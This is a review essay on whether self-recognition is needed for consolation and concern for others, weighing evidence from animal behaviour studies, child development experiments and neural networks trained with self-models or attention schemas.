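The standard method compares the period after a fight with a matched control period. An observer follows the victim for five or ten minutes after the fight, noting each friendly contact, when it happened and which animal started it. For the control, the observer follows the same animal on another day soon afterwards, at about the same time and in similar company, but with no fight beforehand.

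Researchers call a pair of periods "attracted" if the first contact comes sooner after the fight than in the control period, and "dispersed" if it comes later. If fights made no difference to bystanders, the two kinds of pair would be about equally common. A large surplus of attracted pairs therefore shows that something about the fight brings bystanders and victims together.

Contact between a bystander and the victim of a fight is not enough to show consolation. The victim may have sought the contact, so researchers count only contact that the bystander starts. Even then, the bystander may be protecting itself, because losers sometimes attack whoever is nearby. It may also be making peace on behalf of the aggressor, who may be its relative. Researchers test these explanations by checking who makes contact and what happens next. A bystander seeking safety should be one that the victim often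 attacks, whereas a consoler should usually be the victim's relative or friend.

Many studies also test whether the contact calms the victim. Primates scratch and groom themselves more when they are anxious or have been given drugs that cause anxiety. If consolation works, victims that receive it should scratch less than those that don't. But a calmer victim does not prove that the bystander meant to calm it. *Monkey see, monkey feel?* points out that fights also upset bystanders, which may seek contact to calm themselves.

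### Chimpanzees and bonobos

De Waal and van Roosmalen named the behaviour in 1979 after watching chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo. They assumed the contact calmed the victim but did not test this, and they did not separate contact that bystanders offered from contact that victims sought.

The first test of whether consolation calms victims came almost 30 years later and found no such effect. *Triadic postconflict affiliation in captive chimpanzees* (Koski and Sterck, 2007) compared periods after fights with control periods, using 643 pairs for victims and 576 for aggressors. Bystanders made contact with aggressors as often as with victims, and victims were no less stressed after being consoled, whoever consoled them.

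A year later, Orlaith Fraser and others reached the opposite conclusion after studying a group of about 30 chimpanzees at Chester Zoo, where contact reduced signs of stress in the victims of fights. According to National Geographic's *Chimps console each other to reduce stress after fights*, the chimpanzees most often consoled those with whom they had valuable social ties.

Victims at Chester almost never turned their aggression on bystanders after a defeat, but victims in Koski and Sterck's group did so more often. This difference may explain the results. Koski and Sterck later found that bystanders who had made contact with a victim were less likely to become its next target. Contact with a victim may therefore be comfort in one group and self-protection in the other, even though both groups belong to a species that recognises itself.

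Contact with aggressors can also have more than one purpose. Romero, Castellanos and de Waal (2011), in *Post-Conflict Affiliation by Chimpanzees with Aggressors*, found that further aggression was less common after such contact, which is consistent with bystanders trying to appease the aggressor. But the contact came disproportionately from the aggressor's close companions, who had less reason to fear the aggressor. Wittig and Boesch (2010), in *Receiving Post-Conflict Affiliation from the Enemy's Friend Reconciles Former Opponents*, compared consolation, self-protection and peacemaking as explanations for post-conflict contact among wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire. They concluded that a friend of the aggressor can make peace on its behalf.

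The evidence from bonobos gives more support to the idea that consolation helps victims. *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin* (Palagi and Norscia, 2013) analysed ten years of observations. Contact from a bystander made further attacks on the victim less likely whether or not the victim had asked for it, but it reduced the victim's anxiety only when the bystander offered it unprompted. *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others* (Clay and de Waal, 2013) studied 36 bonobos at a sanctuary and found a weaker calming effect. Victims scratched less than usual after consolation, but the difference between consoled and unconsoled victims was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

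Juvenile bonobos consoled more than adults did. Clay and de Waal take this as evidence that comforting does not depend on advanced abilities that emerge only with age. Self-recognition could still be a precondition for consoling, since juveniles may already recognise themselves. But if a richer self-model produced more concern, we would expect adults to console at least as much as juveniles.

*Within-species variation eclipses between-species differences in Pan consolation* (Brooker, Webb and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 bonobos and 50 chimpanzees. The researchers expected bonobos to console more because bonobos are reputed to be gentler and more sensitive to emotion. But the two species hardly differed, with bystanders offering contact in 55 of 116 bonobo events (47%) and 72 of 160 chimpanzee events (45%).

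These rates are probably too high, because the researchers did not collect matched controls. Using earlier studies, they estimated that chance could account for 11 of the bonobo cases and 9 of the chimpanzee cases. Removing those would lower the combined rate from 46% to about 39%.

### Elephants, birds, dogs and wolves

Elephants seldom fight within their herds, so in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) reassure others in distress*, Plotnik and de Waal (2014) looked for any sign of distress rather than fights. Such signs included a roar with the ears forward and the tail raised. They studied 26 elephants at a park in Thailand and recorded 84 distress events, each with a matched control period. They compared the two periods for each bystander separately, counting only contact that the bystander started. In 134 comparisons, contact came sooner or only after the distress event, and in 7 it came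 sooner or only in the control period. Bystanders mostly put their trunks to the other elephant's mouth or genitals, and many chirped, as elephants do when they are close together.

It is less certain what the bystanders were responding to. Only 12 of the 84 events had an identifiable cause, such as a helicopter or an attack by another elephant. In the rest, something unseen may have frightened the whole group. Plotnik and de Waal argue that the bystanders were reacting to the distressed elephant, since they showed signs of agitation only after it did. But the researchers accept that some elephants may have been slower to notice the same threat.

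The elephants' other behaviour fits both explanations. In 157 of the 171 pairings with physical contact, the bystander adopted the same agitated posture as the distressed elephant. In 30 of 42 events with enough elephants present, the group bunched around the distressed animal, but elephants also do this to defend their young against predators. Plotnik and de Waal did not test whether contact calmed the elephants, and they call the behaviour "reassurance" rather than consolation.

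Among birds, the best-known evidence comes from ravens and rooks. In *Do Ravens Show Consolation?* (2010), Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar took up a question that earlier researchers had asked about chimpanzees. Newen and colleagues cite this study and two others in rating consolation in corvids as strong and the evidence as convincing. In rooks, only mates make friendly contact after a fight, and either bird may start it. They may be comforting each other, but they may also be showing the rest of the group that they are allies.

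Reviewers disagree about dogs and wolves. Clay and de Waal (2014) list both among the animals whose consoling seems to aim at reducing another's distress. Newen and colleagues rate the two species jointly as weak and call the evidence suggestive rather than convincing. Part of that evidence concerns dogs' friendly behaviour towards people after a conflict, which may be a poor guide to how dogs treat one another.

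### Monkeys

In 1996, de Waal and Filippo Aureli compared chimpanzees with four species of macaque and found that only the chimpanzees consoled others. They suggested that macaques may lack the mental ability to recognise another's distress and respond to it, or may have the ability but risk an attack if they approach a victim, because many macaques live in strict hierarchies.

Japanese macaque mothers showed no sign of distress when their offspring were attacked and did not comfort them afterwards, even though a mother has little to fear from her own infant. This favours the first explanation.

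Later work on other macaques favours the second explanation. Tonkean macaques live in unusually tolerant groups, and a 2014 study found that they console others. Brooker and colleagues contrast them with less tolerant macaque species, in which researchers have not found consolation. No macaque has passed a standard mark test without training, so self-recognition is unlikely to explain this difference.

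In two other monkey species, bystanders touch victims but seem to be protecting themselves. Stump-tailed macaques respond to a victim with brief sexual contact rather than grooming, and this contact does not come from the victim's relatives. *Self-Protective Function of Post-Conflict Bystander Affiliation in Mandrills* (Schino and Marini, 2012) provides stronger evidence of self-protection. Mandrill victims often attacked bystanders, and most of the contact came from the bystanders they attacked most. Contact made such attacks less likely but did not reduce the victims' scratching.

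Social risk may also explain differences among chimpanzees. In the Budongo Forest in Uganda, bystanders consoled victims after only 3.3% of fights, no more than expected by chance. In the Mahale Mountains in Tanzania, they did so after about 22%. Brooker and colleagues note that the Budongo chimpanzees have a steeper hierarchy. Different teams studied the two communities, so some of the gap may come from their methods. But both communities belong to the same subspecies and presumably recognise themselves equally well, so a self-model can't explain the difference in consoling.

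### Mirror results set against consolation

The table combines these findings with the mirror results. "M" marks a species whose self-recognition is disputed. By the standard Gallup and Anderson applied in 2020, that is every species except chimpanzees and orangutans. "C" marks a species for which researchers disagree about whether its behaviour is consolation or about how good the evidence is.

| | Consoles | No known consolation |
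|---|---|---|
| **Reported to recognise itself** | Chimpanzee; bonobo (M); gorilla (M); Asian elephant (M, C) | Orangutan; bottlenose dolphin (M); beluga whale (M); Eurasian magpie (M); Indian house crow (M); cleaner wrasse (M) |
| **No known pass** | Tonkean macaque; raven; rook (C); dog (C); wolf (C); prairie vole (C) | Long-tailed, Japanese and Barbary macaques; Guinea baboon; brown capuchin; meadow vole; stump-tailed macaque (C); mandrill (C) |

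The table shows no overall link between the two abilities. Four of the ten species in the top row console others (40%), compared with six of the fourteen in the bottom row (43%). If we remove every species marked M or C, the chimpanzee is the only remaining species that both recognises itself and consoles others.

The pattern de Waal predicted appears among primates. Three of the four primates in the top row console others, but only one of the eight in the bottom row does. This was the original evidence for the co-emergence hypothesis. Among the other animals the pattern is reversed, with one of six consoling in the top row and five of six in the bottom row.

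Gorillas are the hardest case for Gallup. He doubts that they recognise themselves, yet researchers have reported consolation in captive groups. He could reply that gorilla bystanders are only calming or protecting themselves, but that reply would also weaken the evidence from chimpanzees.

Corvids show why the comparison should be between species, not families. Magpies and house crows have passed the mark test, and ravens and rooks console others, but no corvid in the table is known to do both. A single entry for corvids would combine these results and put the whole family with the apes.

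### Why a match between species would be weak evidence

Even a clear correlation would not show that self-recognition makes consolation possible, partly because related species are not independent cases. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas may all have inherited both abilities from one ancestor. If so, they count as one case of the two abilities occurring together, and elephants are the only other case in the table. Likewise, the macaques, the baboon and the mandrill belong to one family and may lack both abilities because their common ancestor did. The primates would then provide only one comparison, between apes and monkeys, which also differ in brain size and many other ways.

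A phylogenetic analysis would address this problem by using the family tree to estimate how often each ability arose or disappeared, then checking whether the two tended to change together. Newen and colleagues compare distantly related animals, but they do not run this kind of analysis or rate mirror performance. With so few independent cases, a phylogenetic analysis would be unlikely to detect anything but a very strong link.

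Researchers also choose which species to study. Brooker, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *The expression of empathy in human's closest relatives, bonobos and chimpanzees*, acknowledge a bias towards chimpanzees in research on social intelligence. Researchers who run mirror tests have similarly favoured large-brained animals. If both groups start with clever, social species, those species have more chances to appear in the top left of the table.

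The reversed pattern outside the primates may be an accident of the same kind. Many animals probably neither recognise themselves nor console others, but few researchers would set out to show this. Adding these animals to the bottom right of the table would make the link between self-recognition and consolation look stronger. The table's percentages are therefore poor estimates for a random sample of species.

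Both measures also miss some animals that have the ability being measured. If self-recognition and consolation always occurred together, and each measure independently detected 60% of the species that have them, only 36% of those species would appear to have both abilities. Another 24% would appear to have only the first, 24% only the second, and 16% neither. The data could therefore show many exceptions even if the link were perfect.

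Observers are especially likely to miss consolation in some species. They need fights to study it, and orangutans spend much of their time alone. Newen and colleagues give chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a single strong rating for consolation, but the studies they cite for it cover chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas. "No known consolation" may also mean that nobody has looked for it, which is probably true of the cleaner wrasse.

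Defenders of the precondition view can also argue that prairie voles and ravens have a self-model that the mirror test fails to detect. But each time they argue this, they make the mirror test weaker evidence for the view as well as against it.

Comparing individuals of the same species would avoid most of these problems. Only about 40% of chimpanzees pass the mark test, so researchers could test whether those that pass console more than those that fail. Consoling also seems to be a stable trait. *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities* (Webb, Romero and colleagues, 2017) followed two groups for ten years and found lasting differences between individuals.

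Brooker and colleagues had the kind of data this comparison needs, but they analysed age, sex, rank and social ties, not mirror performance. They found that younger apes console more than older ones, so a study of mirror performance and consoling would have to allow for age. If young apes also failed the mark test more often, self-recognition could appear to reduce consoling even if it had no effect. The study would also have to allow for friendship, because chimpanzees mostly console those they are close to, and a chimpanzee with few friends has fewer chances to console.

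### Profiles in place of a ladder

The co-emergence hypothesis treats animals as standing on higher or lower rungs of one ladder, with self-recognition and consolation both near the top. The five-part profiles that Newen and colleagues propose do not assume this. They rate each ability as absent (0), weak (2) or strong (4), then average the ratings within each dimension. Applying that method to their published ratings gives these scores:

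| Dimension | Rats and mice | Great apes | Dogs and wolves | Corvids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering another's emotional state | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Registering another's situation | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Perspective-taking | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Flexible behaviour | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Social coordination | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Consolation is one of the five abilities within social coordination, but its ratings do not follow the rest of the profile. Rats and mice get the highest rating for consolation, 4, despite scoring 0.4 for perspective-taking. Dogs and wolves match the apes on perspective-taking but get only 2 for consolation. If these abilities rose together, an animal near the bottom for understanding others should not be at the top for comforting them. The rodent rating rests on less certain evidence than the rating for apes, so this mismatch could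 shrink.

Newen and colleagues note that canids and corvids have similar profiles, although their ancestors separated long ago and their brains have different structures. They attribute the similarity to convergent evolution, in which distant relatives develop similar abilities because they face similar problems, in this case living in groups. Canids score higher on registering emotion, while corvids score higher on registering the situation. But the gap in registering emotion comes entirely from the rating for mimicry, where the evidence on corvids is only suggestive.

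Each group gets the score of its best-performing species, so a raven's success also counts for jays. Anyone who added mirror self-recognition to the profiles would need to split the groups back into species to avoid the same mistake.

The profiles are more useful for distinguishing acts of comfort that look alike. Newen and colleagues predict that rats will respond less appropriately than adult humans when a companion's problem is complicated, because rats register distress but understand little about its cause. They also see a limit to apes' concern for others. A person may feel sorry for a child who has lost an arm but is playing happily in a sandpit, foreseeing difficulties the child does not yet feel. Nobody has found such concern for future suffering in apes, although chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors and console one another after fights.

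## Whether self-recognition comes before comforting in children

Studies of children avoid many of the problems of comparing species. Researchers can test the same child for self-recognition and comforting while both abilities are emerging, and compare children who recognise themselves with children of the same age who don't. If self-recognition is a precondition for sympathetic concern, no child should show such concern before passing a fair test of self-recognition.

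### The broken teddy bear

The psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler produced the best evidence for this prediction. Her chapter in Lamb and Keller's *Infant Development* (1991) describes an experiment with 36 children in Zurich, aged 16 to 24 months. A woman who had spent half an hour playing with each child brought a teddy bear to a second session. After about 20 minutes, the bear's arm came off, apparently by accident. The woman sobbed quietly for two and a half minutes and said once that her teddy was broken. The child's mother was in the room but stepped in only if the child asked her to.

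For the mirror test, an experimenter put blue eye shadow on the child's cheek. Children passed if they found the mark on their own face or called the reflection by their own name. Different students ran the two tests, without knowing each other's results.

Half of the children tried to comfort the woman, mend the bear or draw their mother's attention to the problem. Another ten stopped playing and watched the woman, looking serious and puzzled, but did nothing. The other eight soon lost interest. Bischof-Köhler counted only the 18 children who responded actively as empathic. Her totals and correlation imply these numbers:

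| | Responded actively | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised themselves** | 18 | 4 |
| **Did not recognise themselves** | 0 | 14 |

The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80. Older children did better on both tests, but the correlation was still 0.68 after Bischof-Köhler controlled for age. She later reported a similar pattern in experiments with 126 children.

Fourteen children are too few to show that no child helps before recognising itself. Even if 15% of children who don't yet recognise themselves would help, a sample of 14 would include no helpers about 10% of the time. The researchers also first sorted the children by overall impression, then looked for objective criteria that reproduced the sorting.

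The experiment doesn't support de Waal's idea that self-recognition turns personal distress into concern. If he were right, some of the younger children should have caught the woman's distress and gone to their mothers for comfort, but none did. Bischof-Köhler suggests that the acted grief was too mild to be contagious. She thinks a child who can picture itself from the outside can also identify with another person, and so reacts to that person's situation as if it were its own.

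In 1982, Johnson also reported a link between self-recognition and altruistic behaviour. In 1992, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and others gave children a mirror test and collected reports from home of how they responded to acted distress, such as trouble breathing or a bumped foot. They also had strangers pretend to be in pain in front of the children when they were 18, 21 and 24 months old. Self-recognition was associated with both showing concern and trying to help.

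But *helping* may be more closely related to self-recognition than concern is. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* reports that toddlers' helping correlates with self-recognition, while the evidence on concern is mixed. One study that measured self-recognition through a questionnaire for mothers found a correlation with concern, but studies that used recognition tasks did not. Self-recognition may therefore have more to do with a child's ability to help someone in distress than with whether the child cares.

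### Concern in the first year

Zahn-Waxler later co-wrote a paper that provides some of the main evidence against self-recognition as a precondition. In *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months*, Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler (2011) observed 37 infants while their mothers pretended to be hurt and while a video showed another infant in distress. The infants showed modest concern before their first birthdays. This concern grew gradually, with no sudden change around the age when children begin to recognise themselves. Helping and comforting were rare in the first year and became much more common in the second.

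Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months. At each visit the infants saw their mother and an experimenter pretend to be in pain, and watched a video of a crying baby. For comparison, they also saw their mother read aloud from a science textbook and watched a video of a babbling baby. Coders rated the infants' concern from 0 to 3, based on signs such as a sober or sad expression directed at the victim. At 3 months, average concern was 0.64 for the distressed people and 0.25 for the calm ones. At 6 months, the averages were 1.02 and 0.27.

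No infant tried to help at 3 or 6 months, but 14% did at 12 months and 41% at 18 months. Infants who responded with more concern and curiosity in the first six months were more likely to help at 18 months. Davidov and colleagues conclude that concern needs only an implicit self–other distinction, which is present very early in life. In support of this, *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports that infants can tell recordings of their own cries from another infant's.

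The conflict with the Zurich experiment comes partly from how researchers define concern. Davidov and colleagues count a sober face turned towards the victim as concern. Bischof-Köhler did not count her ten puzzled children as empathic, although they looked sober, stopped playing and kept watching the woman. At least six of the ten had failed the mirror test, because only four children in the study passed it but did not respond actively. Some of these six would probably have counted as showing concern by Davidov and colleagues' standard.

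Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, doubt that such a slight expression of concern is enough. They tested 127 infants between 6 and 18 months and compared their reactions to a crying and a laughing experimenter. At 6 months, infants showed slightly more concern for the crying experimenter, but those who scored higher on concern also tended to be more upset. The researchers therefore interpret the early reactions as emotional contagion or general arousal. Infants' concern for their mother was not correlated with their concern for the experimenter until 18 months, when the researchers think true concern had emerged.

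Even so, the timing does not fit well with self-recognition being a precondition for concern. On the same scale from 0 to 3, concern for the crying experimenter rose by about 0.5 points between 10 and 14 months and by about 0.3 between 14 and 18 months. Most of the growth therefore came before 18 months, the age at which Western children typically begin to pass the mirror test. Paulus and colleagues gave the mirror test at 18 months, and 45% of the 73 children who took it passed. Passing was unrelated to concern for the experimenter. It was weakly related to concern for the mother, but only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any effect is positive.

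Comforting is harder to explain as contagion than a facial expression is. In *Early empathy development*, Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025) tested infants from rural Uganda and from around York in England at 9 and 18 months. An adult faked a minor accident, such as hitting a finger with a toy hammer, and then acted as if in pain. In the control condition, the adult faked the same accident but showed no pain and did not respond to the infant, so the researchers could check whether infants were only trying to get an unresponsive adult's attention.

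| Infants who comforted their mother | Uganda | UK |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months, mother in pain | 16% | 9% |
| 9 months, control | 0% | 2% |
| 18 months, mother in pain | 37% | 25% |
| 18 months, control | 3% | 5% |

At 9 months, only ten infants comforted a mother in pain, and the coders counted acts as simple as a pat or offering a toy. Vreden and colleagues also found that concern at 9 months did not predict comforting at 18 months, unlike the early responses in the Israeli study. But 9 months is well before the usual age of mirror self-recognition, so even a few genuine cases would show that some comforting comes first.

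Like the Israeli study, this one infers the order from the age at which children usually recognize themselves, not from mirror tests of the same infants. As with the voles, defenders of the precondition view could reply that an implicit self–other distinction is already a basic self-model.

### Berlin and Delhi

Kärtner, Keller and Chaudhary (2010), in *Cognitive and Social Influences on Early Prosocial Behavior in Two Sociocultural Contexts*, tested whether self-recognition is a universal precursor of helping. They compared 38 toddlers in Berlin with 39 in Delhi, all about 19 months old. As in the Zurich study, an adult became upset over a broken toy.

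Toddlers in the two cities were equally prosocial, but self-recognition correlated with prosocial behaviour only in Berlin. Toddlers whose mothers valued obedience more also tended to be more prosocial. Kärtner and colleagues propose that a toddler can help by joining in with what another person is trying to do, without thinking of that person as having separate feelings.

In *Empathy and Self-Recognition in Phylogenetic and Ontogenetic Perspective* (2012), Bischof-Köhler replied that something else in the experiment may have made the Delhi children sad or prompted them to help. She proposed a different set-up and raised the possibility of false results on the mirror test.

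The contrast between the cities is also less certain than it looks. A study of 39 children would miss a true correlation of 0.3 slightly more than half the time, so the link may exist in Delhi but be too weak to detect reliably. The Delhi toddlers who helped without recognising themselves are harder to dismiss, unless the mirror test misclassified them.

### Whether the mirror test works everywhere

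The mirror test seems to misjudge some children. *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition* (Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues, 2011) reports giving a simplified version to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to 6 years, and to children in other countries. In some non-Western samples, hardly any children touched the mark. It is very unlikely that most of the older children lacked a concept of themselves. Broesch and colleagues suggest that the failures may reflect differences in how much cultures encourage children to act independently.

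Children in one rural community in Vanuatu passed the mirror test later than children in Western samples. Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, tested 56 children there aged 17 to 36 months. Only 29% passed, the youngest at 24 months, but most children were passing by the end of their third year. Those who passed were also more likely to groom themselves or look embarrassed in front of the mirror, so the test seems to be valid in this community.

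Which children seem to have the better self-model can depend on the task. *Cultural differences in self-awareness* reports that Scottish infants did better than Zambian infants on the mirror test, while Zambian infants did better on a task that required them to notice that their own body was in the way.

Misleading failures like these could hide a real link between self-recognition and comforting in Delhi, but that explanation fits places with very low pass rates better. In another comparison, Kärtner and others found that toddlers passed more often in urban India than in rural India.

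### Explaining the link

Even if self-recognition is not strictly necessary for comforting, the link between the two in Zurich and Berlin needs an explanation. Age alone does not explain it, since Bischof-Köhler controlled for age statistically and Kärtner and colleagues tested toddlers of nearly the same age. But children of the same age can still differ in language, memory and imagination. A child who talks well, for example, may find it easier both to name its reflection and to ask its mother to mend the bear.

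Such a shared cause could produce all of the age-adjusted correlation of 0.68 in Zurich only if it correlated at about 0.82 with both self-recognition and comforting, since 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67. Language probably isn't related that closely to both. The ability to imagine things that aren't present is a better candidate, and Bischof-Köhler herself thinks self-recognition depends on it. The 0.82 figure is uncertain, because with only 36 children the true correlation between the two abilities could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.83.

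Newer evidence is consistent with a role for imagination. *The me beyond the mirror* (2025) surveyed the caregivers of 199 children aged 14 to 54 months about how each child described itself, recognised itself, reacted to its own wrongdoing and sought independence. Prosocial behaviour and pretend play were each independently related to overall self-awareness scores. But the same caregiver rated everything about a child, and one who thought highly of the child could have inflated all the scores. The researchers say the causes are not yet known.

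Parents could also encourage both abilities. In studies in Vanuatu and Canada, infants whose mothers imitated them more during play did better on the mirror test. Paulus and colleagues found that concern for the experimenter grew more between 10 and 14 months in infants whose mothers were more responsive to them. But this was only one of six comparisons, and responsiveness did not predict growth at other ages or in concern for the mother. Kärtner (2018) argues in *Beyond dichotomies* that caregivers shape toddlers' rough prosocial impulses to fit what their culture expects. If so, toddlers in some cultures could become helpful without first becoming more self-aware, as the Delhi results suggest.

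Getting children to recognise themselves earlier would help to tell these explanations apart. According to Neuroscience News' *Touch and See*, researchers used small vibrating discs to prompt toddlers to touch their own faces, and the toddlers recognised themselves in a mirror about two months earlier than expected. If self-recognition makes comforting possible, these toddlers should also start comforting others sooner. If both abilities depend on imagination or language, the discs should have little effect on when comforting starts.

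Self-awareness may also give children new reasons to help. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes a study that measured how pleased children were from their posture. Two-year-olds were equally pleased whether they helped someone or watched another person do it. Five-year-olds were more pleased when they had helped, especially in front of an audience, so they seem to have cared about how they looked as well as whether the person got help. Bischof-Köhler thinks that a self-aware child, who can understand that another person is suffering, may also enjoy it if the two are on bad terms. Her experiment could not have shown this, because the woman with the teddy bear had been friendly to every child.

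## Artificial agents built to model themselves

Researchers can add a self-model to an artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. They train one network with a self-model and one without on the same examples, then compare how the two deal with other agents. Unlike children and apes, the networks don't differ in age, upbringing or friendships. But adding a self-model also gives a network more parts and something extra to learn, so a good experiment has to rule these out as causes of any difference in behavior.

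Much of this work draws on attention schema theory, a theory of consciousness by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano.

### Awareness as a model of attention

The brain processes some signals more deeply than others. In *The Attention Schema Theory*, Graziano (2017) proposes that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention to help control this process, much as it uses a model of the body to help control the limbs. The attention model leaves out neurons and synapses, and represents attention only as a kind of mental grasp of things. Graziano thinks this is why people say they have a non-physical awareness. His theory doesn't address why experience feels like anything.

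In support, he cites experiments in which people directed attention to something they were not aware of seeing, but controlled that attention less well than when they were aware of it. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that attention schema theory involves two separate inferences. The first is that the brain uses a model to control attention, and the second is that the same model supplies the information behind claims such as "I am aware of the apple". An attention schema would be a self-model even if the second inference were wrong.

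Graziano also thinks people apply this model to one another. To predict whether Frank will sit in a chair, you need to know whether he is aware of it. Brain imaging suggests that some of the same areas are involved in a person's own visual awareness and in attributing awareness to others. Graziano concludes that to treat people with care, a machine must be able to attribute consciousness to itself and to them. "Without that capacity, our computers are sociopaths," he writes. He repeated the argument in a 2023 essay, which Futurism reported. According to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of a later interview, he still believes that we are building sociopathic machines.

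This is a version of the precondition view, but Graziano accepts that human sociopaths attribute consciousness to themselves. He thinks they lack an automatic perception of consciousness in others. So even in his account, modelling one's own awareness does not guarantee concern for others. Perceiving awareness in others may not guarantee it either, because a pickpocket has to keep track of what the victim is aware of.

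### Judging another network's attention

In a neural network, "attention" is a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more influence than others. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of combining attention with a second component that stores information from earlier steps. The agents worked in teams to avoid ghosts in one game and clean a maze in another. In the arrangement closest to Graziano's theory, the second component learned to predict the agent's attention and could switch parts of it off. This arrangement did best in both games, but the researchers called the results preliminary and its advantages "marginal".

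*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) adapted the design to test social abilities more directly. The study used transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. Each network first learned to sort pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Networks with an attention schema also learned to predict their own attention, a task with a weight of 5% in their training.

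The researchers then recorded the attention patterns of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of them. Another network, the receiver, had to learn to tell real patterns from scrambled ones. It could adjust only its final layers, so it had to rely on what its earlier layers had already learned. The table gives the receivers' average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
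|---|---|---|
| **Sender with a schema** | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| **Sender without a schema** | 54.58% | 52.78% |

On average, a schema in the sender raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, and a schema in the receiver raised it by about 6. The receiver's schema helped by 10 points when the sender also had one, but by less than 2 when the sender had none. The self-model therefore made a network much easier for others to read, but only somewhat better at reading them.

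It is less clear that self-prediction caused this. A network with a schema also switches off some of its attention, and the researchers recorded its patterns after this step, when they contained more zeros. Scrambling may be easier to detect in such sparse patterns. The experiment did not test this explanation by including a network that switched off attention without predicting it.

The second experiment tested whether the schema helped only by making the network more complex. The researchers retrained the networks on a new pair of picture categories instead of attention patterns. Networks with a schema did no better than the others, which suggests that the extra parts do not help with every new task. But the researchers calculated that their test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, and advise caution about the result.

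### Painting a picture together

In the third experiment, two networks coloured in the same image over many turns. Each could see what its partner had already coloured but not what it was about to choose. Both received the same reward on each turn:

*R* = 0.5*n* / (1 + 1.7*m*)

Here *n* is the number of newly coloured pixels and *m* is the number that both networks chose. If a pair coloured 20 new pixels without overlapping, it earned 10. One overlapping pixel cut that to about 3.7, so the reward strongly favoured networks that anticipated each other's choices.

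Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs earned 1.91, and pairs without a schema earned 1.76. Pairs with two schemas earned about 16% more than those with none and overlapped about 6% less.

In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues think the partner had learned to predict the schema network, but the schema network hadn't learned to predict its partner. This fits the first experiment, in which the sender's schema mattered most. But a network that colours few pixels is also easy to avoid, even for a partner that can't predict it.

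### Learning to predict oneself

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, suggest why a self-model might make an agent easier to read. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews. Some of the networks also had to predict the activity of their own hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Training reduced the combined error:

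*L* = *w*<sub>c</sub>*L*<sub>c</sub> + (*w*<sub>s</sub>/*n*)(*â* − *a*)²

*L*<sub>c</sub> is the classification error, *a* is the activity of the *n* hidden units, and *â* is the network's prediction of that activity. The weights *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub> set how much each task counts. Training changes both *a* and *â*, so a network can reduce its prediction error by predicting its activity better or by making its activity easier to predict.

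The researchers expected the networks to become simpler, and measured their complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of connection strengths in the final layer. If most are close to zero, the network makes little use of many of its connections. The second was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses. Before measuring, they removed the outputs used for self-prediction so that all the networks compared had the same structure.

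Self-prediction reduced both measures on all three tasks, and the second generally fell further when self-prediction had more weight. Accuracy stayed about the same except in the two smallest digit networks, which failed to learn the digits properly when self-prediction had the most weight.

Premakumar and colleagues propose that simpler agents make better partners because others can predict them more easily. They give the example of lions hunting together, where some drive the prey towards another lion waiting in ambush. But the networks in their experiment worked alone, so it tested simplification and not cooperation. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, overstate the result when they credit the experiment with showing "prosocial autocatalysis", in which agents become better at predicting others and more predictable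 to them. The experiments by Farrell and colleagues are better evidence for that claim.

#### Does the extra task only use up spare capacity?

The simplification may come mostly from adding a demanding task, whether or not that task involves self-modelling. A network with hundreds of hidden units has more capacity than it needs to classify digits, and any demanding extra task might leave less of it for needless complexity. This would also explain why the smallest networks, which had the least spare capacity, broke down.

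A network could also do well at self-prediction without learning much about itself. If it reduced all its hidden activity to zero and always predicted zero, its predictions would be perfect. It couldn't classify digits with no hidden activity, but it could reduce that activity somewhat, and this might make it look simpler on both measures.

Premakumar and colleagues compared their self-predicting networks only with networks that had no extra task. A better comparison would include networks with an equally demanding task unrelated to themselves, and networks with a direct penalty on high activity. If those networks became just as simple, self-modelling itself would not explain why an agent becomes easier to predict. Farrell and colleagues' experiments have the same gap, because their complexity test did not measure whether a different extra task would also make a network's attention easier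 to read.

Self-models can also help agents that never meet another agent. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that robots with more independent ways of moving gained more from a self-model. The number of these movements accounted for 90% of the variation in the benefit. *When does Self-Prediction help?* explains mathematically why predicting its own internal representations can help an agent learn an ordinary task. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) added an attention schema to transformers to manage their attention rather than to improve their dealings with others. A self-model's usefulness in a joint task is therefore weak evidence that self-models are inherently social.

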